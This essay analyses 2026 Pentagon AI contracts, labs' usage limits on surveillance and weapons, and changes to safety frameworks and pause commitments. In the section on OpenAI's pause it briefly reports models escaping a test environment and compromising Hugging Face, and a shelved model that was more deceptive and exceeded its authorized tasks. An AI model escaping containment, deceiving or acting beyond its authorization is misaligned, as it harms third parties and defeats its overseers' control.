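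OpenAI also reported that the Pentagon considers mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it. But Tech Policy Press inferred from the Pentagon's insistence on "any lawful purpose" that the government thinks such surveillance is sometimes legal. The two sides may mean different things by "mass surveillance". If officials do not count analyzing purchased data as surveillance, they can sincerely call mass surveillance illegal and still want to analyze the data.

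### Why OpenAI trusts its filters more than a promise

OpenAI argues that its agreement has more guardrails than any earlier contract for classified AI, including Anthropic's. It says other labs had reduced the safeguards in their models and relied mainly on usage policies. OpenAI instead promised to keep control of its "safety stack", the technical, policy and human controls between a model and its users. The stack includes classifiers (programs that detect prohibited requests), which OpenAI can run and update. OpenAI employees with security clearances would also take part.

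The contract limits the models to the cloud, so the Pentagon can't install them on "edge" devices such as drones. OpenAI believes this rules out fully autonomous weapons, which would need a model on board. *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Altman also told employees that if the model refused a task, the government would not force the company to make it comply.

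Many critics gave this argument too little credit. If OpenAI can monitor requests and update its filters, it might notice and stop a prohibited use, whereas Anthropic could do neither and had to trust its customer. The arrangement is also hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's complaint that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation, because a supplier that runs and updates its own filters has more power to interrupt a military user than Anthropic did.

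Tillipman agrees that technical controls could be the most meaningful protection in the deal, because they can prevent a use, while a contract usually offers a remedy afterwards. But the published text does not settle what happens if the filters block a lawful use. OpenAI could cite its control of the safety stack, and the Pentagon could cite its right to all lawful uses. Hegseth's January directive supports the Pentagon's position, since it directs officials to use models "free from usage policy constraints" that may limit lawful military applications.

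Altman described the filters as something the government puts up with. He hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough for officials to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". He also expected at least one competitor, presumably xAI, to tell the Pentagon, in effect, "We'll do whatever you want." OpenAI may therefore keep control over its filters only as long as its models are clearly better than those of a more compliant rival.

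Limiting the models to the cloud also offers less protection than it seems to, because a model can contribute to a strike without being installed on a weapon. Tillipman cites Washington Post reporting that Claude was proposing targets for the US campaign in Iran through Palantir's system on classified networks. Whether a human then makes a real decision or just approves a list depends on military procedure, which OpenAI does not control.

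OpenAI says it could terminate its agreement with the Pentagon if the Pentagon violated the terms. Duffy points out in *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* that Anthropic also thought it was free to walk away. Under ordinary procurement rules, a contractor in a dispute usually has to keep working and claim money later. If OpenAI's deal is an "other transaction" agreement, a flexible type of contract outside those rules, the company has only the remedies it negotiated. Either way, the prohibited use would already have happened by the time OpenAI withdrew its model.

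### The clause on "minimal refusal rates"

In September 2026, The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* described a contract document in which the Pentagon also asked OpenAI for models with "minimal refusal rates" for national security work. A separate paper, which the Pentagon and OpenAI signed on February 6, indicated that OpenAI had accepted the document's contents.

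OpenAI denied this. A spokesman said the Pentagon had proposed the phrase in a draft, that OpenAI rejected it, and that the final agreement leaves it out. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, withdrew the confirmation within hours, and days later said it was not the final one. The Intercept had asked only for executed contracts, and none of the pages it received was marked as a draft.

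If OpenAI's account is correct, the company refused a Pentagon demand in private, got its way and kept the contract. That would fit Judge Lin's conclusion that officials objected to Anthropic's publicity more than to its terms. It would also mean that private bargaining can protect some limits, although rivals could not have followed an example they didn't know about. If the original confirmation was right, OpenAI had less control over its own filters than it told the public.

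The February 27 contract does not resolve the matter, because the government blacked out the text of the section that shares a heading with the disputed clause. It also blacked out a section called "System Oversight", which might show whether OpenAI can monitor its models. A readable clause provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside combatant commands and other "warfighting support settings", helping government staff use the system. OpenAI presents its cleared staff as a safeguard, but that clause describes them as technical support. They could serve both purposes, but an engineer whose job is to make the model useful to a commander would find it awkward to veto its use.

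### What the backlash added

After the agreement drew protests from employees and customers, Altman asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief negotiator, to rework it, according to Axios' *Scoop*. Under the first new sentence, consistent with applicable laws, the model "shall not be intentionally used" for domestic surveillance of US persons or nationals. In the second, the Pentagon understands this to prohibit deliberate tracking or monitoring, including through "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

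Purchased data had been a central issue in Anthropic's talks. *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the AI Innovation Ecosystem*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, cites an Axios report that the last offer to Anthropic would have let the government collect and analyze Americans' location data, browsing histories and financial information. Nolan (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*, cites reporting that Anthropic had sought guarantees similar to those in OpenAI's amendment. The Pentagon agreed to wording on purchased data with OpenAI three days after punishing Anthropic.

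The amendment may be stricter than existing law. Legal experts told Nolan that the government can lawfully buy data from brokers and have an AI system analyze it, which could amount to mass surveillance. A contract that prohibits monitoring Americans with purchased data would forbid something the law allows, as Anthropic's limit did. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI said the new wording was a significant improvement in the surveillance terms but did not address autonomous weapons.

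How much the amendment forbids depends on the word "intentionally" and on how the contract defines "domestic surveillance." Suppose the Pentagon buys a set of phone location records. If an analyst asks the model to follow one named American for a month, the amendment appears to prohibit this as deliberate tracking. If the analyst asks which phones came near a foreign consulate, and the results identify 300 Americans, the Pentagon could call that an incidental result of foreign intelligence work. Tillipman warns that the word "intentionally" could leave the prohibition with little effect unless the contract defines domestic surveillance to include such foreseeable results.

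The other phrase, "consistent with applicable laws", might only introduce the ban, or it might limit the ban to what the law already prohibits. Tillipman considers the second reading more likely, given the structure of the rest of the agreement, and it would leave interpretation to the Pentagon. EFF, a digital rights group, objects that the government has long read those laws loosely enough to permit mass surveillance. The best argument against the second reading is the sentence on purchased data, which would have little point if it banned only what was already illegal.

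OpenAI also announced that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, including the NSA, would not use its services without a new agreement. It published no contract language for this exclusion, whose scope depends on which organizations count as intelligence agencies. In *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, Poulson reports that the company had an active $3.5 million contract with Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare branch, when it announced the amendment. Officers including Paul Nakasone, who now sits on OpenAI's board, have led Cyber Command and the NSA at the same time.

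When the amendment became public, the two sides had agreed on its wording but had not signed it. In September, OpenAI told The Intercept that its signed agreement includes the restrictions it had announced. The Intercept's articles describe the February 27 contract but no signed amendment.

A Pentagon official explained the change very differently, telling Axios it showed that the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place". The Pentagon's position was that it had no intention of spying on Americans and would put that in writing for a company that negotiated reasonably, but would not let a private company dictate how it carried out its mission. But if the Pentagon was always willing to exclude purchased data, it is hard to explain why the subject came up so late in Anthropic's talks and was missing from OpenAI's first contract.

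### Google's "should not"

Google's contract covers the same two uses in weaker language. Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026) quotes the reported text, in which both sides accept that the model "is not intended for, and should not be used for" mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". OpenAI's contract uses "will not" and "shall not", which normally create obligations. "Should not" usually expresses a recommendation, and "not intended for" describes what the parties intended.

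Google's clause is broader than OpenAI's in one respect, because it explicitly counts target selection as part of autonomous weapons. It also applies whether or not another rule requires human control. But the reported text does not define "appropriate" oversight, and the grammar makes it unclear whether the phrase about oversight applies only to weapons or also to surveillance. If it applies to both, the parties would not even be discouraging mass surveillance when a human supervised it.

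Other terms weaken the limit further. Google has no right to control or veto lawful government decisions about operations, and it must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. Bullock told Nolan that if a safeguard stopped the government from doing something lawful, Google would have to remove it. Bullock found no such duty in the published part of OpenAI's contract. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the Centre for the Future of Intelligence called Google's terms "strictly weaker" on the available evidence. Bullock cautioned that OpenAI had disclosed little of its contract and that other clauses might undermine its assurances.

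The duty to adjust filters may matter more than the choice between "shall" and "should". A supplier that cannot see how the military uses its model will seldom learn of a broken promise, but a filter can block a use the supplier doesn't know about. OpenAI at least claims to decide when its filters change. Google has reportedly given the government that decision, which would leave Google no legal or technical way to enforce its limits.

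Google described its approach as responsible. According to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026), a spokesperson said the company was providing access to its commercial models under "industry-standard practices and terms" and supported work such as logistics, cybersecurity, translation and the defense of critical infrastructure. Google has a reasonable point that much military work does not involve surveillance or killing, but the contract does not confine Gemini to that work.

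### The May agreements and what followed

In its May 1 announcement, the Pentagon gave "lawful operational use" as the purpose of all seven agreements but published no wording on surveillance or weapons. Nolan reports that Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon accepted terms similar to OpenAI's and xAI's. Any of them may have negotiated further limits in private. Some may have had less reason to try, because Microsoft and Amazon mostly provide the Pentagon with cloud hosting and Nvidia mainly supplies chips. Control over filters would mean little for Reflection even if its contract granted it, because a customer that runs an open model on its own computers can usually change or remove the safeguards.

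The agreements reduced the Pentagon's dependence on any one company. Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026) quotes the Pentagon's announcement, which promised an architecture that "prevents AI vendor lock". Ten weeks before the announcement, defense officials had admitted that replacing Claude would be very difficult. A lab that threatens to withdraw over a usage limit now has much less leverage than Anthropic had.

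No company appears to have announced tighter or looser terms since May. On August 31 the Pentagon added Grok and ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, its general AI platform, which already offered Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). This widened access to the models without any announced change to the limits. In September an OpenAI spokesman repeated the company's three restrictions, and the Pentagon denied that any active contract with OpenAI contained the phrase "minimal refusal rates".

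Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) described the ruling later that month as a victory for the Pentagon. The ruling gave officials no new reason to offer better terms. By March, the General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, had already drafted a similar clause that would forbid AI systems to refuse a request because of the supplier's own discretionary policies. If the Pentagon adopted such a clause, OpenAI could hardly keep the control over its filters that it describes as its main protection.

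### Support for Anthropic in words

OpenAI supported Anthropic on several points while taking the business Anthropic had lost. Altman publicly endorsed Anthropic's two limits before he signed OpenAI's agreement. OpenAI told the government that it should not designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and asked it to offer the same terms to every lab and try to resolve its dispute with Anthropic. On March 2, Altman was still pressing for Anthropic to get those terms.

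OpenAI's request for equal terms would have helped Anthropic if the terms had been good enough. It also made Anthropic look unreasonable if it refused them, and Altman wrote that "everyone should be willing to accept" them. At the staff meeting before the deal, one of OpenAI's national security executives blamed Amodei for the breakdown, saying he had offended Pentagon leaders, partly through blog posts. The Pentagon then cited OpenAI's agreement as proof that it would deal with reasonable companies and that Anthropic had "personal vendettas".

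Most of the industry did less. Duffy observed in early March that Amazon, Google, Palantir and the big defense contractors had said almost nothing publicly about the designation, and called their silence acquiescence to a precedent that others would later use against them. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton School told Nolan that the companies could have "closed ranks" but let the administration play them off against one another. Anthropic's industry support in the D.C. Circuit came from individual employees and trade groups such as CCIA. Companies can oppose a penalty through a trade group without putting their own names on the brief, but this makes their opposition a weaker signal to other labs.

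These statements are still some evidence, because a company that wants a government contract takes a small risk by telling the government that it has treated a competitor unfairly. But a lab can oppose the designation without committing to keep the limit. It may have no objection to "any lawful use" and simply worry that it could be blacklisted next. Refusing to sign until the Pentagon lifted the designation would have been much stronger support, but none of these companies did that.

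Some critics of the contracts also opposed letting the labs set the limits. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that it was worrying for private corporations to make decisions about warfare, including the design of guardrails, that are ultimately the state's responsibility. On this view, the Pentagon is right about who should not set the limits, but public rules would be better than a secret contract.

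### Did the norm spread, erode or make no difference?

One reading of these contracts is that Anthropic's norm spread in a weakened form. OpenAI and Google both address mass surveillance and autonomous weapons in their agreements, and Google speaks of a "private and public sector consensus" against using AI for them without appropriate human oversight. Companies that saw nothing wrong with these uses would have had no need to mention them. OpenAI's surveillance clause also became stronger after a public outcry in which people compared the company with Anthropic. Far fewer people would have read the contract closely if Anthropic had not publicly refused a few days earlier.

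Two expectations are involved, but only the first spread. The first is that nobody should use AI for mass surveillance of citizens or for killing without human control. OpenAI, Google and the Pentagon all say they accept it. The second is that a responsible supplier should turn down a contract that lets the customer decide whether the law allows these uses. Anthropic turned down such a contract, but no rival that wanted the Pentagon's business did the same. OpenAI's amendment came closest, but only on surveillance. xAI has made no known commitment to either expectation.

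Another reading is that the norm eroded with each signature. The change from OpenAI's deal to Google's fits this well. OpenAI negotiated when the Pentagon urgently needed a replacement for Claude, and it kept control of its filters. By the time Google signed, the Pentagon already had two other suppliers, and Google's terms were weaker. Google also described itself as part of a "broad consortium" of companies doing such work, which is consistent with each signature making the next look more normal. A Google DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the company seemed to hope people had moved on and that this was "the new normal".

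The full sequence of contracts fits the undercutting explanation less well. xAI signed first and apparently kept no limits, so OpenAI's contract was an improvement on xAI's. A decline from OpenAI to Google is a single comparison between companies with different histories. Google had dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance a year earlier, and may have cared less about the wording than OpenAI did. Neither company said it would have held out if a rival had not signed, which would have been the clearest sign of undercutting. Altman made his remark about xAI after OpenAI had signed, and it was about how long the government would tolerate OpenAI's filters.

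The third possibility is that Hegseth's January directive would have led to these contracts even if Anthropic had signed. It gave officials 180 days, until about July 8, to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services, and all the agreements came before then. xAI had accepted the standard before Amodei's refusal became public. On February 23, officials were already insisting that OpenAI and Google would have to accept it too, and The New York Times reported that Google was close to a deal. R Street Institute also described the xAI agreement as settled, and the other two as close, before the break with Anthropic.

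This reading explains the central clause better than the other two. The Pentagon demanded the same wording from everyone by a deadline, and got it. A rival's acceptance is therefore poor evidence that Anthropic's refusal backfired.

The directive is only part of the explanation. On February 23 sources told Axios that OpenAI was "not close" to an agreement, but it signed four days later. The Pentagon had sped up its talks with competitors because it expected to lose Anthropic, so the dispute almost certainly brought OpenAI's deal forward. The dispute may also have improved OpenAI's bargaining position, since officials had just expelled their only supplier for classified work and needed a success. The directive also called for fewer supplier limits, so it cannot explain why an amendment added one.

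Rivals probably accepted "any lawful use" because of the directive, while the confrontation affected when OpenAI signed and what it later added on surveillance. It is plausible that safety norms eroded after that, but the evidence is mainly Google's leaked wording. The Intercept is still waiting for the government to release Google's and xAI's classified-network contracts. If xAI's contract includes OpenAI's surveillance clause, that would suggest that the Pentagon granted the request for equal terms and that the limit spread even to a company that had not asked for it. If Google sought a binding clause and the Pentagon refused because it had other suppliers, the evidence for erosion would be much stronger.

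## Whether commitments on developing dangerous models changed too

The Pentagon's demands concerned usage limits, not labs' commitments on developing dangerous models. The dispute could still have weakened those commitments, for example by making labs more afraid of falling behind. Whether it did depends partly on how the commitments were already changing before 2026.

### How safety frameworks spread without a confrontation

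Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy was based on if-then commitments. For example, if a model became able to help people make biological weapons, Anthropic would have to add stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. The company grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels largely undefined, because it did not yet know what much more capable models would need.

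Anthropic hoped that its rivals would copy the policy, in what it called a "race to the top". OpenAI (2023) published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Anthropic (2026) counted their adoption of similar frameworks among the policy's successes. This is probably the clearest case of one AI lab's safety commitment spreading to others, and it involved no refusal, penalty or lost contract.

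Anthropic's example was one of several causes. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had introduced the idea of such policies, according to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. The British government also asked leading labs to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025 and not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they could not keep below limits they had set themselves.

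In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research institute GovAI, Williams and Freund counted 12 companies with frameworks in early 2026, so at least four of the Seoul signatories had missed their deadline by a year.

By then, legislators had begun to require the largest developers to publish frameworks, through California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to satisfy the Californian and European rules. These rules mainly codify the duty to have a framework, and the company still decides how much to promise in it.

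### How well labs keep voluntary promises

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, such as testing models before release. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on their public disclosures about keeping these commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, while the average was only a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, where the average was 17 percent and 11 companies scored zero.

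A company that scored zero in that study disclosed nothing relevant, but it may still have acted. Companies have good reasons to keep quiet about their security. But if outsiders can't tell which labs protect their weights, rivals can't either, so a lab that would follow a rival's example can't tell whether the rival kept its promise. The chemical industry's Responsible Care program had a similar weakness while its members graded their own progress.

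Anthropic has reported some breaches of its own policy. In the policy's first year, it finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that the shorter one led to rushed work. That may well be true, but the change also shows how a lab can resolve a breach by changing the rule. Zhu's figures suggest that such changes were common across the industry well before the dispute.

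### The pause commitment that Anthropic dropped

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on February 24, 2026, the day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum. The previous version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), publicly committed Anthropic not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptably low. This implied that Anthropic would pause if the safeguards were not ready, even if its competitors did not.

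The new version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), no longer contains that commitment. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic still commits to its existing ASL-3 protections. At higher capability levels, the old policy would have required security strong enough to stop government hackers from stealing a model, but this is now a recommendation.

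Anthropic mainly argued that the danger depends on what every developer does. If a careful lab paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful lab would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic was now using this reasoning, which also underlies the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game, to explain why it would no longer promise to act alone.

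Anthropic gave other reasons too. It had hoped that a model crossing a danger threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but its tests could not show clearly when that happened. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests did not prove that the risk was high. Slower laboratory trials ended only after more powerful models had come out. Anthropic also cited an "anti-regulatory political climate" and said that no company alone could build the safeguards at the higher levels.

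Anthropic replaced the pause commitment with a promise to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must explain why the company thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. A separate Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals, which Anthropic does not treat as hard commitments.

Williams and Freund at first reacted badly to the new policy. They thought releasing a dangerous model after promising to pause would cause a scandal, while reporting that the risk was high would attract much less attention. They also noted that Anthropic had let people believe the old commitment was more binding than it was. They later viewed the change more favorably because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise it would not keep.

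### Whether the ultimatum explains the timing

Anthropic said that the new policy was unrelated to its negotiations with the Pentagon, and most of the evidence supports this. The company's board must approve changes to the policy, so Anthropic is unlikely to have rewritten it on the day of the ultimatum. Dropping the pause commitment also gave the Pentagon nothing it had asked for. The penalties came three days later, so they cannot have caused the change.

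Anthropic also had a more immediate reason to revise the policy, because it was close to having to act on its old promises whatever the Pentagon did. On February 10, according to its page of policy updates, the company concluded that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not yet fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but that this ability was becoming hard to rule out with confidence. If a model crossed that threshold, the old policy required Anthropic to make a detailed case that it had the risks under control. Version 3.0 dropped that requirement.

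The law is a weaker explanation. California's act, in force since January 2026, holds large developers to the frameworks they publish, which gives them a reason to promise less. But Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate document, so it did not have to loosen this one.

The dispute and the new policy may still be indirectly linked. Talks with the Pentagon had been going on since the previous fall, so they probably overlapped with the drafting of the policy. The administration that pressed Anthropic to drop its usage limits also opposed much AI regulation, and Anthropic listed the political climate among its reasons for the new policy. The dispute and the policy may therefore partly share a cause, even if neither led to the other.

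The argument for dropping the pause commitment also seems to count against the refusal two days later. Another lab could supply the Pentagon, just as another lab could overtake Anthropic during a pause, so neither stand would prevent the harm on its own. One difference is that Anthropic could lose the Pentagon's business and still develop leading models, whereas a long pause might cause it to fall behind. A company may also refuse to take part in mass surveillance because it thinks surveillance is wrong, even if another company then helps. That reason is weaker for pausing alone, because a pause is meant to reduce the overall danger.

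### Promises that depend on competitors

An appendix to version 3.0 sets out when Anthropic will still delay a model. It applies to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic at first defined as those able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. If Anthropic clearly leads in building such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead. It will also delay if necessary to match its competitors' safeguards, but only if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make the same argument. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard at a reasonable price, Anthropic will try to match it but won't necessarily delay.

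Under this rule, a lab in the middle of the pack does not have to act until every other lab has, which in Granovetter's terms is its threshold. Suppose five evenly matched labs all adopted the rule. If none had strong safeguards, none would have to delay first. If all five had them, each would have to keep up with the others. The rule could therefore help preserve high standards, but establishing them would take something else, such as a law or a lab willing to move first.

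The old policy also had an exception for competitors. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. The 2024 version extended this to cases where a rival had passed, or would soon pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards and relax them if rivals were careless, while it now starts from weaker ones and adds to them if rivals are careful. This matters most when a lab can't tell what its rivals are doing, which Anthropic expects to happen often, because uncertainty now favors carrying on rather than caution.

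OpenAI adopted its own clause in April 2025, ten months before the ultimatum. Its *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to lower its safeguards if it rigorously confirms that a rival has released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must publicly acknowledge the change and remain more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time. The clause sets a minimum level of protection, but that level depends on the least careful rival.

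Google DeepMind had made a similar change two months earlier. In the February 2025 version of its framework, it described some safeguards as recommendations for the industry as a whole, and said that whether it adopted them might depend on whether others did. It published this version on the same day Google dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance.

| Company | Exception before the dispute | What happened later |
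|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | From 2024, could relax safeguards if a rival reached a threshold without equivalent ones | Replaced in February 2026 by industry recommendations and the appendix on competitors |
| OpenAI | From April 2025, could relax safeguards after a rival's release, but had to stay above that rival | Announced a rewrite of the framework in August 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | From February 2025, could make some safeguards depend on what others adopted | Issued a third version in September 2025, still before the dispute |

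Before Anthropic publicly refused anything, all three labs had already made some promises conditional on what their competitors did. Anthropic also separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, which resembles what Google DeepMind had done a year earlier. Anthropic was moving toward its rivals' position on development commitments, and competition explains this shift much better than a fight over military contracts does.

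Anthropic's later revisions do not show a steady retreat. In April 2026 it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit, and gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent oversight body, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026), the company wrote that it "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases the appendix does not cover. That version also reduced the number of employees entitled to see fully unredacted reports, though at least 200 must still have access. A promise to consider pausing is much weaker than a promise to pause, but none of these changes is obviously connected to the Pentagon.

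The dispute may have had more effect on security. When Anthropic explained version 3.0, it cited a RAND report's conclusion that the strongest protection against theft by foreign governments would probably require help from the national security community. Three days later the Pentagon moved to exclude the company as a security risk. A lab on bad terms with the military may find such help harder to get, and its rivals may hesitate to count on it. There is no direct evidence that this has happened, and the NSA's reported use of Anthropic's Mythos model suggests that relations with some agencies survived.

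### OpenAI's pause and its causes

Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use Anthropic's new policy as an excuse to weaken their own. OpenAI's conduct that summer does not fit this prediction. In July 2026, its models escaped a test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.

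Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed a broader slowdown. For two weeks, it had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributed these steps to the Hugging Face incident, Astra's abilities and rapid progress in the company's own research. The company estimated that the new monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored.

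OpenAI's pause was limited, since smaller training runs continued, but the company accepted delay and expense without any assurance that others would do the same. Days earlier, Anthropic had said that it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI had taken the Pentagon contract that Anthropic refused, yet OpenAI was the one slowing down, so a company's willingness to resist a government is evidently a poor guide to how it will handle a dangerous model.

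Employees may have had some influence. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if there had been no pause. Several senior safety staff had already gone. Unlike the employees who opposed Google's classified contract, OpenAI's researchers were asking for something their managers also had reason to want after a serious security failure.

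In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* formally classified Astra as the company's first Critical model and described the stronger safeguards for its release. On September 28, Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorized tasks.

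Shelving a model that was nearly ready is stronger evidence of a working commitment than a sentence in a framework. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to shelve it, since customers would not want a deceptive model that exceeds its instructions. It released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so it lost only weeks and kept its position in the market. Incidents and test results are enough to explain all of these decisions without the Pentagon dispute.

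### Proposals for shared limits

In late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading labs signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Anthropic endorsed the statement as a company, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing agreement that a slowdown might be needed but that no lab could risk slowing down alone.

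Five months after the government penalized Anthropic, the company's chief executive was asking officials for help with development limits that would bind competitors too. He still supported a government role in AI, although he objected to officials removing his company's usage limits.

In November, Pachocki proposed a measure that labs could use to set such limits. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) identifies it as perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely continuations, so lower perplexity means better prediction. Each lab would commit not to go below a certain perplexity until it could understand and monitor its models well enough, and would then move on to the next limit.

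Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a broader case on November 30 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted labs to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability and to require proof of adequate safeguards before each increase. Constantin (2026) covered the proposal for The Next Web in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The proposal would give labs a common number for judging whether their rivals were holding back, which Anthropic's appendix lacks.

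Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but saw three problems with this one. It covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, so it misses much of what makes models capable. Labs could easily game it. And a limit on the first stage would push labs to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which can make a model more capable without affecting the measure.

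He disputes how to measure a limit, not whether labs should accept one. By Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's reasoning, such a dispute is more likely to clarify an emerging norm than to weaken it. So far, the labs have exchanged proposals and data, but neither has committed to a shared limit.

A shared limit would also need someone to check the figures. OpenAI began admitting assessors from four outside organizations in November, including METR and Apollo Research, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a similar plan. Amodei wants legislation to cover this too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists embedded evaluators and a speed limit on AI that improves itself among his proposed principles.

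Anthropic and OpenAI were sharing previously private research data nine months after OpenAI took the Pentagon's business, so the lost contract did not end cooperation between the two labs. They might have cooperated sooner or more closely without the dispute.

### A joint answer on cryptography

In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography. The agency also wanted them to limit further work to a small team coordinating with it. The labs had already told the government about weaknesses their models had found in cryptographic methods. They said these weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

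The two companies responded on December 5 in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They did not announce a pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. These measures addressed part of the agency's apparent concern, but the companies did not publicly accept its main request. They may have agreed to more in private, so it is too early to call the statement a refusal.

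The NSA is part of the Pentagon, but its request put the labs in a very different position from February. Both labs received it, and no report suggests that either could win a contract by agreeing first. If only one had paused, the other could have continued the research and perhaps found the same weaknesses. Each therefore had a reason to find out the other's plans before answering, and that kind of communication helped the players in Cason and Mui's experiments.

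This time the government was also asking for more restraint, so the joint answer does not show the labs defending a safety limit against an official who wanted to remove it. An official worried about new attacks could reasonably see a pause as the safer choice. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser favored careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay within one country or a few labs. The episode is better evidence that rivals can coordinate when a government treats them alike than that Anthropic's earlier refusal made OpenAI bolder.

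## How customers, the public and Congress responded

Rivals also watch how outsiders treat the company that refuses and the company that replaces it. In the invented five-firm example, the contract was worth 4 to each firm, but it would be worth less to a firm that lost other customers by signing. Consumers can therefore make it easier for rivals to refuse too, even if the government's penalty stays the same. Legislators can forbid the disputed use no matter which company supplies the model.

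### The rush to Claude

OpenAI announced its agreement with the Pentagon on Friday night, February 27. On Saturday Claude became the most popular iPhone app in the United States, and on Monday it led across all phones, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). One-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's store rose 775 percent that Saturday. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reported that some social media users were urging people to drop ChatGPT.

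The market research firm Sensor Tower (2026) estimated that US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295 percent from Friday to Saturday. New US downloads fell 13 percent that Saturday, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract*.

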